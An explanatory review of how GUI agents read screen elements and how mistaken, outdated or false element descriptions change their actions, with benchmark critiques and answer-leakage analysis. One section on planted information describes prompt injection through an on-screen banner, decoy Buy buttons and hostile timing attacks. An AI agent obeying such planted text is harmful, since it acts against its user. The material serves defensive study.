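# How true and false information about screen elements changes what GUI agents do

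## How a GUI agent reads a screen, and how that information goes wrong

A GUI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks for a person on a phone, in a browser or on a desktop. It takes a request typed in ordinary language, reads the graphical interface, and clicks, types or scrolls to complete the task. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, list search, form filling, online shopping and account management among the everyday uses. Some agents are open source, and others are commercial products such as ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with an agent mode.

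A GUI agent chooses its actions based on its information about the elements on the screen. An element is any item the agent can read or act on, such as a button, icon, field or label. If the agent has wrong information about one element, it can reason correctly and still press the wrong button.

### One step of the loop

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to buy a single train ticket from Leeds to York if it costs less than £15. The phone shows a rail app with two text fields for the stations, an icon of two arrows that swaps them, a price of £12.40 and a green Buy button.

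The agent first receives the screen as a picture, text or both. It identifies the elements that matter, which here are the two fields, the price and the button. It reasons that it should buy because the stations are right and the price is under the limit, so it presses Buy. The app opens a payment page, and the loop repeats with a new capture of the screen until the agent finishes the task, gets stuck or decides to stop.

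Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, write one such step as

a_t ~ π(· | I, h_t, o_t, R_t)

Here I is the user's instruction, h_t a short history of recent screenshots and actions, o_t the current screenshot, and R_t whatever the agent retrieves from a memory of earlier tasks. The model π assigns a probability to every possible action, and a_t is the resulting action. The formula does not include the live app itself. Jiang and colleagues make this distinction explicit by writing o_t = O(s_t), where s_t is the actual state of the page and o_t is the observation it yields. The agent sees only the observation and must infer from it what pressing a button will do.

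Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What's Missing in Screen-to-Action?*, split the step further. In their scheme the model first works out the useful elements from the instruction and the screen, and then derives the action from those elements. They describe each element by its location, its meaning and its use. For the swap icon, such an element description might run: at (980, 410); two arrows that exchange the departure and arrival stations; click. Picking out the right elements is a search problem in its own right. Their collection of 26,207 samples from phones, websites and desktops holds 1,576,068 elements, or about 60 per sample, and fewer than 4% of them help with the task at hand. (GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, made that selection, so the 4% is a model's judgement.)

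### Where element information comes from

A screenshot shows layout, colour and which windows cover others. It doesn't include element names or identifiers, so the model has to recognise, for example, that a green rectangle is a button and estimate its coordinates.

Most platforms also supply the structure, a text version of the interface. On a web page, this is the document object model (DOM), the browser's tree of everything on the page. Operating systems and browsers also expose an accessibility tree so that screen readers can read the interface aloud to blind users. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) explains that on Android this tree records each element's class and bounds, whether it responds to a tap, and a content description, which is a short name the developer writes for elements that show no text of their own. The entry for the Buy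 button might include its type (button), its text ("Buy"), its bounds (a box from (420, 1760) to (660, 1880)), and its clickable status (true).

Software usually flattens this tree into a plain list before passing it to the model. Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues (2026) report in *A11y-Compressor* that these lists keep hidden elements, repeat some items under several tags, and put dialog boxes on the same level as the page they cover. The list still helped their agent. On 358 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, the open model Qwen3-VL-32B solved 15.6% with the flattened tree and 7.0% with the screenshot alone, counting a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeded within 15 steps. In one flight-booking task that opened with a privacy dialog, the agent recognised the dialog from the screenshot but clicked in the wrong places. When given the tree instead, it did not realise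 that the dialog blocked the page and kept trying to press things behind it. Some agents therefore use both the screenshot and the tree.

Screen-parsing software produces text from a picture of the screen. OmniParser V2, the parser that Li, Guo and colleagues used, marks the location of every element it can identify, and a language model can then add what each one means. Because the parser works from pixels, it should not list a button the app never drew, but it or the language model may well call a swap icon "refresh". The agent then receives that guess as text, much as it would receive the interface structure supplied by the platform.

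### Action formats and scores

An agent also needs a way to specify its target. It can give a screen coordinate, such as `click (540, 1820)`; an element's number or identifier in the list, such as `click element 14`; or a text label, such as `click "Buy"`. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* that this choice, called the action format, strongly affects how often false text leads to a wrong click.

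Researchers commonly score single steps against a recording of what a person did. A frequent source is AndroidControl, a dataset of about 15,000 tasks across 833 Android apps. Three measures recur:

- Action-type accuracy is the share of steps where the agent chose the right kind of action, such as click, type or scroll.
- Grounding accuracy concerns location. Grounding means finding the place on the screen that an instruction or intention refers to, and the measure is the share of clicks that land close enough to the recorded target.
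- Step success rate is the share of steps in which action type, location and any typed text are all correct.

Step success rates from two papers are comparable only if the papers use the same scoring rules, and these rules differ. *OS-ATLAS* (2024) accepts a click within 14% of the screen's width from the recorded point, because test data do not always include the element's true outline. On a screen 1,080 pixels wide, that is a radius of 151 pixels. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) uses the same 14% radius for grounding accuracy, but for step success it requires the click to fall inside the element's box. A click 120 pixels below the centre of the Buy button would pass on grounding and fail on step success, and in a real app it might well hit Cancel. The rules for typed text also differ. *Latent World Action Model* requires a match with the recorded text, whereas *GoClick*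 (2026) accepts an F1 score (a combined measure of how much of the answer is right and how much of the right answer is there) above 0.5 on AndroidControl. If F1 counts words, "York station" typed in place of "York" scores 0.67 and passes.

*UI-AGILE* (2025) reports results for two levels of instruction. In AndroidControl-Low, the agent gets a specific instruction for each step ("press Buy"). In AndroidControl-High, it gets only the overall goal and must work out each step itself. False element information can presumably do more damage in AndroidControl-High, because the agent has to decide which element it needs as well as find it. In both settings, a sensible action that differs from the recorded one counts as an error.

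An agent can click in the wrong place because it misread the screen or the task, or because it meant the right target and missed. Grounding accuracy does not distinguish between the two. Choi and colleagues use "grounding error" only for the second kind. If the agent pressed Cancel because it took Cancel for Buy, they would count that as a misreading. They had a language model label GPT-5.4-mini's failures, allowing more than one label per failure. On OSWorld, misreading the visible screen appeared in 73.1% of failures and grounding error in 27.5%. On WebForge, a set of web tasks with dense pages and small targets, grounding error appeared in 70.0%.

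### Mistaken, outdated and planted information

Information about an element can be false for three reasons, which differ in origin more than in appearance.

Mistaken information is wrong or missing by accident. A developer might label the swap icon "refresh" or leave it without a label. If the two station fields have no names, an agent relying on the structure has to guess which one is the destination. On 38 live websites, Zhang and colleagues collected 225 elements whose value in the structure disagreed with the value on screen. Hidden labels or tooltip text caused 160 of these mismatches, and outdated values caused the other 65. Because they were looking for mismatches, these counts don't show how common mismatches are.

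Outdated information was true when the agent captured it. Suppose the fare rises from £12.40 to £17.90 while the agent is thinking. The agent presses Buy, believing the fare is still under the limit, and overspends. The delay between screenshot and action is long enough for such changes to be common. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured a mean delay of 6.51 seconds, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23, on ten OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. Because the test covered only ten tasks on one machine, these figures give little more than an order of magnitude. Jiang and colleagues show an example on the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late and slides over the spot the agent was about to click.

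Jiang and colleagues give a condition for which page changes matter. Let Bind(a, s) be the element or value that action a refers to when the page is in state s. A change matters when Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u), where s_c is the state at capture and s_u is the state when the action takes effect. In the rail app, a new fare changes what "press Buy" means, but a clock ticking in the corner does not.

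Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, divide timing failures more finely. In the rail app, a notice could appear and vanish between two captures (missed). The agent could work from an old capture when the new fare is available in a fresh one (stale). The fare could change after the agent commits to the click but before the app receives it (invalidated). The offer could also expire before the click arrives (late), which can happen without any false information.

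Chen and Wang's experiments distinguish errors caused by old information from errors caused by slowness alone. In one, an agent had to click a balloon drifting at 8 pixels per second. It always succeeded when the interface paused for it and never did when the interface kept running, although its clicks met the deadline. Chen and Wang then held the model call and all the timings fixed and varied only which observation supplied the click position. At speeds of 4 to 16 pixels per second, clicks aimed at the balloon's first position always missed and clicks aimed at its latest observed position always hit, so the age of the information caused the misses. These experiments establish the mechanism, but they used toy tasks built to change while the agent worked and don't measure how often old information causes failures in ordinary use.

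The structure can also be out of date by the time the screenshot is taken. If a fare changes between the two captures, the agent gets the old price from the structure, which is now a stale snapshot, and the new price from the screenshot.

Planted information is content that someone puts on the screen to make the agent err. A banner in the rail app might read "Fare check: select First Class before paying". If such text is meant to make the agent treat it as an instruction, the attack is a prompt injection. A decoy element instead draws the agent's click, as when a second, more prominent Buy button leads elsewhere. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, call software environments "mixed-trust" because the user's wishes, harmless interface content, deceptive prompts and attacker-controlled output can all reach the agent in the same stream. The categories can overlap,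 since a hostile page can time a change to fall within the agent's thinking delay. The frequency of accidental errors is a poor guide to the danger from deliberate ones, because attackers choose the elements that matter and developers' mistakes can fall anywhere.

### How common mistaken information is

*Learning to Denoise Raw Mobile UI Layouts for Improving Datasets at Scale* (Li, Baechler and colleagues, 2022) provides the best count of wrong entries. It describes CLAY, a human re-annotation of Android screens from Rico, a public corpus collected in 2017 from more than 9,700 apps. Fifteen workers compared each node (an entry in the screen's structure) with the screenshot and flagged it as invalid if its box did not correspond to a valid object there. Of 59,555 screens, 22,273 (37.4%) contained at least one invalid node. Zhang and colleagues put the share of invalid nodes at 10.6%.

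These numbers are too low as a guide to what an agent receives. Before labelling began, the CLAY team deleted the obvious junk: tiny boxes, blank boxes, duplicates, and elements that the structure marked as invisible. The workers also did not count elements that appear on screen but are missing from the structure.

The 10.6% figure can also overstate how many elements are missing from the screen, because "invalid" also covers boxes that sit partly off their object and greyed-out items behind a dialog. An audit of 3.1% of the labelled examples during the work found 98.8% of the labels correct, but Zhang and colleagues later had two people check whether 250 flagged candidates were absent from the screen, and both confirmed absence for only 114. Those candidates came from 99 screens and were not a random sample, so simply halving the 10.6% would not give a reliable estimate. The figure is safer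 to read as the share of nodes with some mismatch than as the share of nodes with no element on the screen. The CLAY team traces part of the problem to structures captured out of sync with the screenshot, so some mismatches are outdated rather than mistaken. All the data is from Android, in one corpus that is now nine years old.

Missing labels are far more common. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined 17.4 million elements from Rico and from about half of AndroidControl, a 2024 dataset; the AndroidControl portion contained 7,623 task recordings, 49,822 screens and some 700 apps. They counted a visible element as needing a description if it showed no text and was either an image or something a user can operate. In AndroidControl, about 43% of these elements had no description. For input controls (text fields, checkboxes, switches and pickers), the figure was 73%, or 69% if the grey hint text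 inside a field counts as a name. In Rico, 82% of the elements that needed a description lacked one, but the two datasets differ in their choice of apps and capture method, so the gap does not measure progress over time.

The 43% is an upper bound. Some of those elements are decorative pictures that need no description, which the tree does not distinguish from meaningful ones, and others may still get a name from a neighbouring label. Among tappable graphics without text, which most need a name, the share was 37%. The count also measures only whether a description exists, so an element with a fluent but wrong description counts as described.

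Among those tappable graphics, the ones that people touched while recording AndroidControl's tasks had descriptions 9.0 percentage points more often than the others on the same screens. Agents tested on these recordings therefore have targets that are somewhat better labelled than the graphics around them. This could inflate their scores if the buttons they must press in everyday use are more like the untouched graphics, but the data don't show whether they are.

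## Experiment 1: giving agents true and false element descriptions

In April 2026, Li, Guo and colleagues tested how much one bad entry changes an agent's choice, which we can't tell from the number of wrong or missing entries. They ran five models with correct descriptions of screen elements added to their input, with false descriptions, and with none.

For each step from AndroidControl-High, the models received an overall goal and a screen and had to choose the next action. GPT-4o-mini is a small general model from OpenAI. Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B are general models from Alibaba that read text and images, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. GUI-Owl-7B and OS-Atlas-Pro-7B were also trained on graphical interfaces. All five models date from 2024 or 2025 and are far weaker than the best agents of late 2026, which may respond differently.

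### Scores by model

All scores are percentages. The last column shows how many points the average of the three measures rose or fell compared with the same model's run without descriptions.

| Model | Descriptions | Action type | Step success | Grounding | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | none | 68.1 | 20.9 | 6.9 | |
| | correct | 69.9 | 51.4 | 62.9 | +29.4 |
| | false | – | – | 5.8 | −1.5 |
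| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | none | 58.2 | 32.7 | 39.0 | |
| | correct | 73.8 | 48.3 | 55.8 | +16.0 |
| | false | 55.9 | 32.1 | 37.6 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | none | 68.3 | 53.6 | 56.7 | |
| | correct | 86.0 | 72.3 | 76.5 | +18.7 |
| | false | 66.4 | 49.6 | 53.5 | −3.0 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | none | 72.9 | 37.5 | 53.7 | |
| | correct | 82.6 | 53.8 | 66.1 | +12.8 |
| | false | 71.2 | 35.8 | 48.4 | −2.9 |
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | none | 69.7 | 18.3 | 16.8 | |
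| | correct | 73.3 | 45.1 | 48.5 | +20.7 |
| | false | 54.6 | 16.7 | 15.0 | −6.2 |

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, correct descriptions raised action type by 17.7 points, step success by 18.7 and grounding by 19.8, an average of 18.7. False descriptions lowered the same measures by 1.9, 4.0 and 3.2 points, an average of 3.0.

The table omits GPT-4o-mini's action type and step success scores with false descriptions, but their combined fall can be calculated from the average and the grounding score. The average of the three scores fell by 1.5 points, so their total fell by about 4.5. Grounding fell by 1.1, so action type and step success together fell by about 3.4.

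The average is an awkward measure because one wrong click lowers both grounding and step success. Step success is closer to what a user cares about. Correct descriptions raised step success by 15.6 to 30.5 points. False descriptions lowered it by 0.6 to 4.0 points in the four models with a full set of scores.

GPT-4o-mini gained the most from correct descriptions. Its score for locating the target (grounding) rose from 6.9 to 62.9, while its action-type score rose only 1.8 points. This is probably because the model often chose correctly to click but couldn't work out the target's coordinates, which it could copy from the descriptions. The larger GPT-4o is also weak at grounding. *GUI-R1* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a grounding score of 30.9 for it on AndroidControl-High, and *AndroidControl-Curated* (Leung, Xi and Zuo, 2025) reports 0.0 on a corrected version of the same data.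 So the largest gain in the experiment probably came more from supplying coordinates than from helping the model understand what is on the screen.

False descriptions hurt OS-Atlas-Pro-7B the most. It lost 18.5 points across the three measures, 15.1 of them in action type, which fell from 69.7 to 54.6. Its step success fell by only 1.6 points, so the false text changed the agent's behaviour much more than the number of steps it got right. A step with the wrong action type can't succeed, so the agent was already failing most of the steps where it switched to a wrong type, unless a similar number of other steps began to succeed.

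### How GPT-4o wrote the correct descriptions

Li, Guo and colleagues started from recorded steps, each with an instruction, a screenshot and the action a person took. OmniParser V2 marked the positions of the elements in each screenshot. GPT-4o then picked out the "key" elements, those that helped with the instruction, and wrote a sentence describing each one's position, meaning and function. People screened the results and removed samples with wrong instructions, wrong answers or misidentified elements.

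GPT-4o didn't have to work out what to do. Its prompt included the correct action type, the target area and any text to be typed, and asked which elements helped and how one could reason from them to that action. The paper writes the selection as

M_sel(I, S, U_loc, a) → U*

I is the instruction, S the screen, U_loc the positions from OmniParser, and a the recorded action. M_sel is GPT-4o, and U* is the set of key elements it returns. In ordinary use, an agent has I and S, and may also have U_loc if it runs a parser, but it never has a, because that is what it is trying to find. Since U* depends on a, giving U* to an agent can reveal part of the answer, which researchers call answer leakage.

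The descriptions in the five-model test very probably came from this process. The paper does not say so outright, but it uses the name "key UI elements" for both.

One of the paper's examples shows how direct the leak can be. A user mentions an Amazon sale on November 10 and asks for a reminder on that date. The to-do app has its calendar open, and the recorded action is a click at (719, 1236). GPT-4o listed three key elements:

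- the date "10" at (721, 1239), described as the target date for the reminder
- the heading "November 2023" at (5, 911)
- the OK button at (22, 1801), described as confirming the date

The first position is 2 pixels to the right of the recorded click and 3 pixels below it, about 3.6 pixels away on a screen 1,080 pixels wide. An agent that copied it would almost certainly score a hit without looking at the calendar. The agent would still have to choose between the date and the OK button, but the wording also helps with that choice because it names the 10th as the target and describes OK as a way to confirm the selection.

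GPT-4o also wrote a short chain of reasoning for each sample, and the chain for the calendar sample includes the action type and the exact click. The agents under test probably didn't receive these chains. If they had, GPT-4o-mini should have chosen the right action type on far more than 69.9% of steps.

The leak is much smaller on some other steps. In one example, the user asks to see Leonardo's *Mona Lisa* in the art app Artsy, and the recorded action is to open the app. The five key elements are all fragments of text about the painting from the current screen, such as a caption for a different artist's version. None of them mentions opening an app, so an agent that took the list as a guide might click on a caption and fail. The list leaks more on the later search step. It includes the search bar, where the agent has to type, and a suggestion reading "Leonardo da Vinci", which is close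 to the recorded text, "Leonardo".

Correct descriptions should help most with clicks, because they give the target's position, and least with actions that have no target on the screen. The paper doesn't break down its results by action type, so they don't show whether this is true.

Descriptions written by a model with access to the recorded action could also raise scores by steering the agent towards the annotator's choice when several actions are reasonable. For AndroidControl, introduced in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to describe each task clearly enough that nobody could misread it. Even so, Leung and colleagues found that about 30% of the benchmark had unclear tasks, several valid actions or wrong labels. In one case, the user wants a recipe for venison goulash and the recorded action is to type the search text.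 Clicking the search bar first is just as sensible, but the benchmark marks it wrong.

That effect probably accounts for a minor part of the gain. When Leung and colleagues corrected the flawed tasks, success rates on the hard set rose by 3.1 to 6.2 points across five models, while descriptions raised step success by 15.6 to 30.5 points. They considered correcting only tasks that three strong agents had all failed, and those agents were among the five, so some of the rise from correcting tasks comes from how they chose them. The two sets of models also differ, so the comparison is rough.

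### How much a short list helps

A list of helpful elements makes the task easier even if none of the positions is exact. The collection built by Li, Guo and colleagues has about 60 elements per sample, of which only about 2.2 are key (57,332 key elements across 26,207 samples).

Suppose an agent understands nothing on the screen and picks an element at random from a list that always includes the right target. It would be right about 1.7% of the time with 60 elements and about 45% of the time with 2.2, so shortening the list would make it right about 27 times as often.

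The 46% is slightly too low, because the number of key elements varies. In 26.5% of the samples there is only one, and a random choice from a list of one is always right. The other samples average about 2.6 key elements, which gives a chance of at least 1 in 2.6 (the average of 1/k is never below 1 divided by the average of k). Combining the two groups gives

0.265 × 1 + 0.735 × (1 / 2.6) ≈ 0.55

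A blind choice would therefore succeed more than half the time.

This is an illustration, and real agents don't choose at random. The averages also come from a mix of phone, web and desktop screens, whereas the five-model test used only Android. Li, Bishop and colleagues also recorded steps that aren't clicks, namely scrolling, typing, waiting, going back, going to the home screen and opening an app, and several of these don't involve choosing an element.

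The starting figure of 60 also depends on the source of the list. Android's accessibility trees in the original dataset average 182 to 222 elements per screen across portions of the data, so a random choice from the full tree would be right about 1 time in 200. Li, Bishop and colleagues shortened the tree before giving it to their own agent, keeping elements with text and a few important types such as switches and text fields. That filter can remove clutter without using the right action as input. GPT-4o selected elements with knowledge of the right action, so it could drop others that looked just as promising.

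Li, Guo and colleagues conclude from the gains that a better grasp of key elements improves an agent's reasoning. But the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of knowing what the elements mean from the benefit of knowing which ones the answer involves. Their agents performed much better once someone had found the right elements for them, which suggests that finding those elements is a large part of the difficulty. In the calendar task, for example, the main difficulty is deciding that the 10th matters more than the 9th. A run with accurate descriptions of every element on the screen, or of a few picked without reference to the recorded action, would have helped to separate the two benefits. The gains of 12.8 to 29.4 points are better read as an upper limit on what accurate descriptions of this kind might achieve in these models, though training an agent to write its own descriptions is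 a separate approach with its own results.

### Existing models against the same answer key

The same collection is also a benchmark of how well models identify key elements without help. The model picks out elements as useful and then acts. It gets separate scores for locating the elements, describing what they mean, and using them. The score for use depends on the resulting action, and the overall score is the product of all three.

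| Model | Overall | Locate | Describe | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1-7B | 10.5 | 62.6 | 47.6 | 35.3 |
| GUI-R1-3B | 6.4 | 47.4 | 37.9 | 35.9 |
| UI-R1-3B | 6.3 | 47.1 | 39.7 | 33.7 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 5.4 | 61.9 | 21.1 | 41.0 |
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | 4.5 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.7 | 46.8 | 27.5 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.7 | 48.7 | 9.5 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 22.5 | 30.7 | 11.8 |

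According to the paper's text, existing models score below 10% on locating, describing and using elements. That is true of the overall scores, except for GUI-R1-7B's 10.5, but nearly all the separate scores are well above 10. The overall scores look worse because they are the product of the three separate scores. A model with 50 on each would get 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 overall.

The locating score is hard to interpret for a different reason. For each key element, the distance to the nearest prediction is divided by the screen's diagonal, and the result is subtracted from 1. A screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels has a diagonal of about 2,632 pixels, so a miss by 500 pixels still scores 81 out of 100. Two random points on that screen are about 941 pixels apart on average, which would score 64. Every existing model in the table scored lower. The models can hardly be worse than chance at finding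 elements, so I guess that many answers scored zero, perhaps because the model named too few elements or gave its answer in a form the scoring software couldn't match.

GPT-4o created the answer key by choosing and describing the key elements, using the recorded action and OmniParser's positions. When tested without either, it scored 22.5, 30.7 and 11.8 against that key. Its trouble with coordinates explains some of the gap, but the low describing score is harder to explain that way. This suggests that the choice of key elements depended heavily on knowing the recorded action. If so, a model can lose points for failing to guess what GPT-4o picked with hindsight. For example, it might lose points for ignoring the five fragments about the *Mona Lisa* and opening Artsy.

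As one check on the quality of the key elements, the paper reports that for most action types, more than 90% of the elements have text that appears in the accompanying reasoning. GPT-4o wrote both the descriptions and the reasoning in response to the same prompt, so this shows that its output is consistent, but it is weak evidence that these are the elements an agent needs.

### How much the false descriptions hurt

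Incorrect descriptions slightly increased the share of failed steps. It rose from 67.3% to 67.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 62.5% to 64.2% for GUI-Owl-7B, from 81.7% to 83.3% for OS-Atlas-Pro-7B and from 46.4% to 50.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Li, Guo and colleagues write that incorrect descriptions "significantly increase task failure rates", but their experiment measured single steps rather than whole tasks.

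The paper gives no error bars, repeated runs or significance tests for these figures, and it doesn't give the number of AndroidControl steps behind them. Li, Bishop and colleagues divided the dataset's test data into four overlapping parts of roughly 3,500 to 4,500 steps, so 4,000 is a reasonable rough estimate. With that many steps, sampling alone could make two independent runs of the same agent differ in step success by about 2 points (a 95% margin). Only Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 4.0-point fall in step success is clearly larger than that. OS-Atlas-Pro-7B's 15.1-point fall in action type is also far larger than sampling alone would explain.

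This estimate is probably too strict, because the agents presumably faced the same steps in each run, which removes much of the sampling error. The direction is also consistent, since all four models with complete scores did worse on all three measures, and GPT-4o-mini did worse on grounding and on the other two combined. I think the harm is real, but for most of these models it is too small to measure well from one run.

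Another reason for caution is that the paper has two sets of baseline scores for the Qwen models on AndroidControl-High. The main comparison of methods gives one set and the description experiment gives the other:

| Model and measure | Main comparison | Description experiment | Difference | Fall with false descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, action type | 47.8 | 58.2 | 10.4 | 2.3 |
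| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, step success | 38.9 | 32.7 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, grounding | 46.5 | 39.0 | 7.5 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, action type | 68.7 | 68.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, step success | 47.1 | 53.6 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, grounding | 59.7 | 56.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The two baselines differ by more than the measured harm on every measure for the 3B model, but only on step success for the 7B model. These differences partly cancel in the averages, which are about 1 point apart for each model.

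After rounding, all six scores in the first set match those that Luo and colleagues published in 2025. So Li, Guo and colleagues probably copied those baselines from that paper and ran the models themselves for the description experiment. This would make the discrepancy less damaging, because it would reflect two different test set-ups, whereas the runs with and without false descriptions presumably shared one. The two GUI-trained models have identical baselines in both places.

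These scores depend on details of the set-up. *ScaleTrack* (2025) found that earlier papers had organised the inputs for AndroidControl-High differently, including their descriptions of the agent's past actions. Leung and colleagues raised success rates by 6.9 to 11.5 points by changing the scoring rule to accept any click inside the target's box, instead of requiring a closer match to the recorded point. Any of these choices can change step success by more than the false descriptions did, so a comparison is only convincing if everything else stayed fixed.

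The largest gap in the paper is that it doesn't explain how anyone made the descriptions false. There are several possibilities, and they would test different things. In the rail app from the previous section, a false description might:

- put the Buy button at the position of the Cancel button
- give the right position but call the button "Save for later"
- describe a button that isn't on the screen
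- describe the clock and the battery icon accurately, as if they mattered to the purchase

An agent that copies coordinates would fail with the first description but might still succeed with the second. It could notice that the third doesn't match the picture. The last is unhelpful rather than false, but the paper sometimes calls its false descriptions "misleading", which could include it.

The public code doesn't settle the question. In May 2026, the front page of zjukg's *UILoop* repository listed commands for training, for running and scoring agents on AndroidControl-High, and for the new benchmark. It had no commands for producing or adding false descriptions, and it described the benchmark data as still "being finalized".

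The experiment also had no run with extra text that was neither helpful nor false. A longer prompt could by itself lower an agent's score by a point or two, which would look the same as harm from false information in three of the five models. Length is a less likely explanation for OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, whose action type score rose by 3.6 points with correct descriptions and fell by 15.1 with false ones. If length alone caused that fall, the correct descriptions would have had to make up the same loss and add another 3.6 points.

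Qwen2.5-VL-7B started at 53.6% step success, so it had roughly as much room to fall as to rise. Correct descriptions closed 40% of the gap to a perfect score, while false ones removed 7% of its successes. A low starting score therefore doesn't fully explain why the gains were large and the losses small. The agent may have relied on the image when the text looked wrong, or the false text may rarely have concerned the element it needed. We can't tell which without knowing the method. Other tests found much larger harm when the false information was about the value or target the agent needed.

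## Experiment 2: better element information without the answer

An agent may fail to find an element, not know what it does, or misread its current state. In the rail app, the agent might miss the Buy button, mistake the swap icon for "refresh", or overlook that the ticket type is already set to "return". GPT-4o's descriptions could help with all three problems, but GPT-4o had seen the right action before writing them. In other experiments, researchers have tried to supply better information without that advantage by training the agent, listing every element, redesigning the interface or adding a guide.

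### Training an agent to describe elements itself

UI-in-the-Loop, a training method by Li, Guo and colleagues, teaches the model to write its own element descriptions before it reasons and acts. At test time the model sees only the instruction, the screenshot and its earlier actions. The training labels are GPT-4o's descriptions, and it's normal for labels to contain the answer. The 3,471 training samples are separate from the test data.

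The method uses reinforcement learning. The model writes five answers for each screen, software scores them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. The location reward is the locating score from the benchmark of key elements:

r_loc = (1/n) Σ (1 − d_i / D)

Here n is the number of key elements, d_i is the distance from key element i to the nearest element the model listed, and D is the screen's diagonal. The description reward compares the two texts instead:

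r_desc = (1/n) Σ sim(t_i, t̂_i)

GPT-4o's description of key element i is t_i, the model's own is t̂_i, and sim measures how close they are in meaning. The use reward, r_use, is 1 if the action is right and 0 otherwise. A click must have the right type and position, and typing, scrolling or opening an app must have the right type and text. For other actions the type is enough. The total is

r = r_format + 4 · r_loc · r_desc + 5 · [r_loc · r_desc > 0.5] · r_use

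The format reward is 1 if the answer has the required layout. The square bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so a correct action adds nothing to the reward until the model has located and described the elements well enough. Suppose the model clicks correctly and scores 0.9 for location. With a description score of 0.5, the product is 0.45 and the total is 1 + 1.8 = 2.8. With a description score of 0.6, the product is 0.54 and the total is 1 + 2.16 + 5 = 8.16. The aim is for the model to learn the elements before the actions.

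In practice the threshold mostly tests the descriptions, because the location score is so lenient. It is also hard to meet. On the benchmark of key elements, the finished 7B model averaged 86.4 for location and 49.3 for description, which multiply to about 0.43 as fractions. On many of those screens, it would probably have received no reward for a correct action.

The trained models did far better on AndroidControl-High than the same models without training, and better than the same models with GPT-4o's descriptions supplied. The figures are step success rates in percent:

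| Model | No aid | Descriptions supplied | UI-in-the-Loop training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.7 | 48.3 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.6 | 72.3 | 76.3 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 37.5 | 53.8 | 64.7 |
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | 18.3 | 45.1 | 57.6 |

Some of this gain comes from learning AndroidControl's conventions rather than from understanding elements. Training that includes AndroidControl samples teaches a model, for example, to open an app directly instead of tapping its icon. The trained 7B model beat GUI-R1-7B, another agent trained by reinforcement learning, by 24.6 points on AndroidControl-High, but by only 3.2 points on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding elements in professional desktop software. The two leads aren't directly comparable because ScreenSpot-Pro doesn't test the choice of action, but a model that had become much better at finding elements in general should have gained more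 there.

Li, Guo and colleagues tried to separate the effects by adding one reward at a time. They compared plain fine-tuning on recorded answers with three versions of reinforcement learning: the use reward alone, the use and location rewards together, and the full method, which adds the description reward. Adding the location reward raised grounding accuracy by 7.9 points in the 3B model and 8.6 in the 7B model. Adding the description reward then raised step success by 11.1 and 13.7 points.

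Subtracting those last gains from the final scores leaves 59.4 for the 3B model and 62.6 for the 7B model. So the description reward accounts for about 29% of the 3B model's total improvement and 60% of the 7B model's. With the paper's other set of baselines, the shares are 35% and 47%. This is decent evidence that learning to describe elements adds something to ordinary task training, though the paper reports no repeated runs.

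The description reward still mixes two skills. In the calendar task, GPT-4o described the "10" as the target date for the reminder. A model that learns to write such descriptions learns both to identify an element and to decide that it is the one to press.

In a hand count on 100 test steps, the trained agent still made 1 location error, 8 description errors and 31 errors of use. In most of these errors, the agent read the elements correctly but chose the wrong action.

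### Listing every element on the screen

A more direct test is to give a model an accurate list of everything on the screen and leave the choice to the model. *GUI-360°* (2025) does this with 26,284 recorded steps in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. In one condition, models saw a screenshot and answered with coordinates. In the other, they also received the list of usable controls from Windows' accessibility interface, with a number drawn on each control in the screenshot, and answered with a control's number and name. These are the step success rates in percent:

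| Model | Screenshot only | Screenshot and control list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8 | 39.2 |
| o3 | 17.9 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5 | 8.6 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.5 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned on the same dataset | 50.1 | 25.8 |

The three OpenAI models, all from 2025, gained 19 to 36 points even with an unshortened list. Their main problem was probably locating elements on the screen. In a separate test that supplied the reasoning for the next step and asked only for its position, GPT-4.1 hit the target 11.4% of the time and GPT-5 25.3%. A numbered list lets a model select an element without estimating its position. It also names icons, which helps the model understand what they do, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the names.

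The gains are probably larger than they would be on other tasks. The recorded steps came from an agent that ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and had the same list of controls. The researchers kept only its successful runs, so a closely related model had already completed every step with that list.

The Qwen models did worse with the list, especially in Excel, where a screenshot contains about 410 controls on average. The general model fell from 12.8% to 3.6% there, and the fine-tuned one from 45.1% to 7.4%. A small model may perform poorly with such a long list. The fine-tuned model may also have adapted to answering with coordinates. The list and the answer format changed together, so either explanation could be right.

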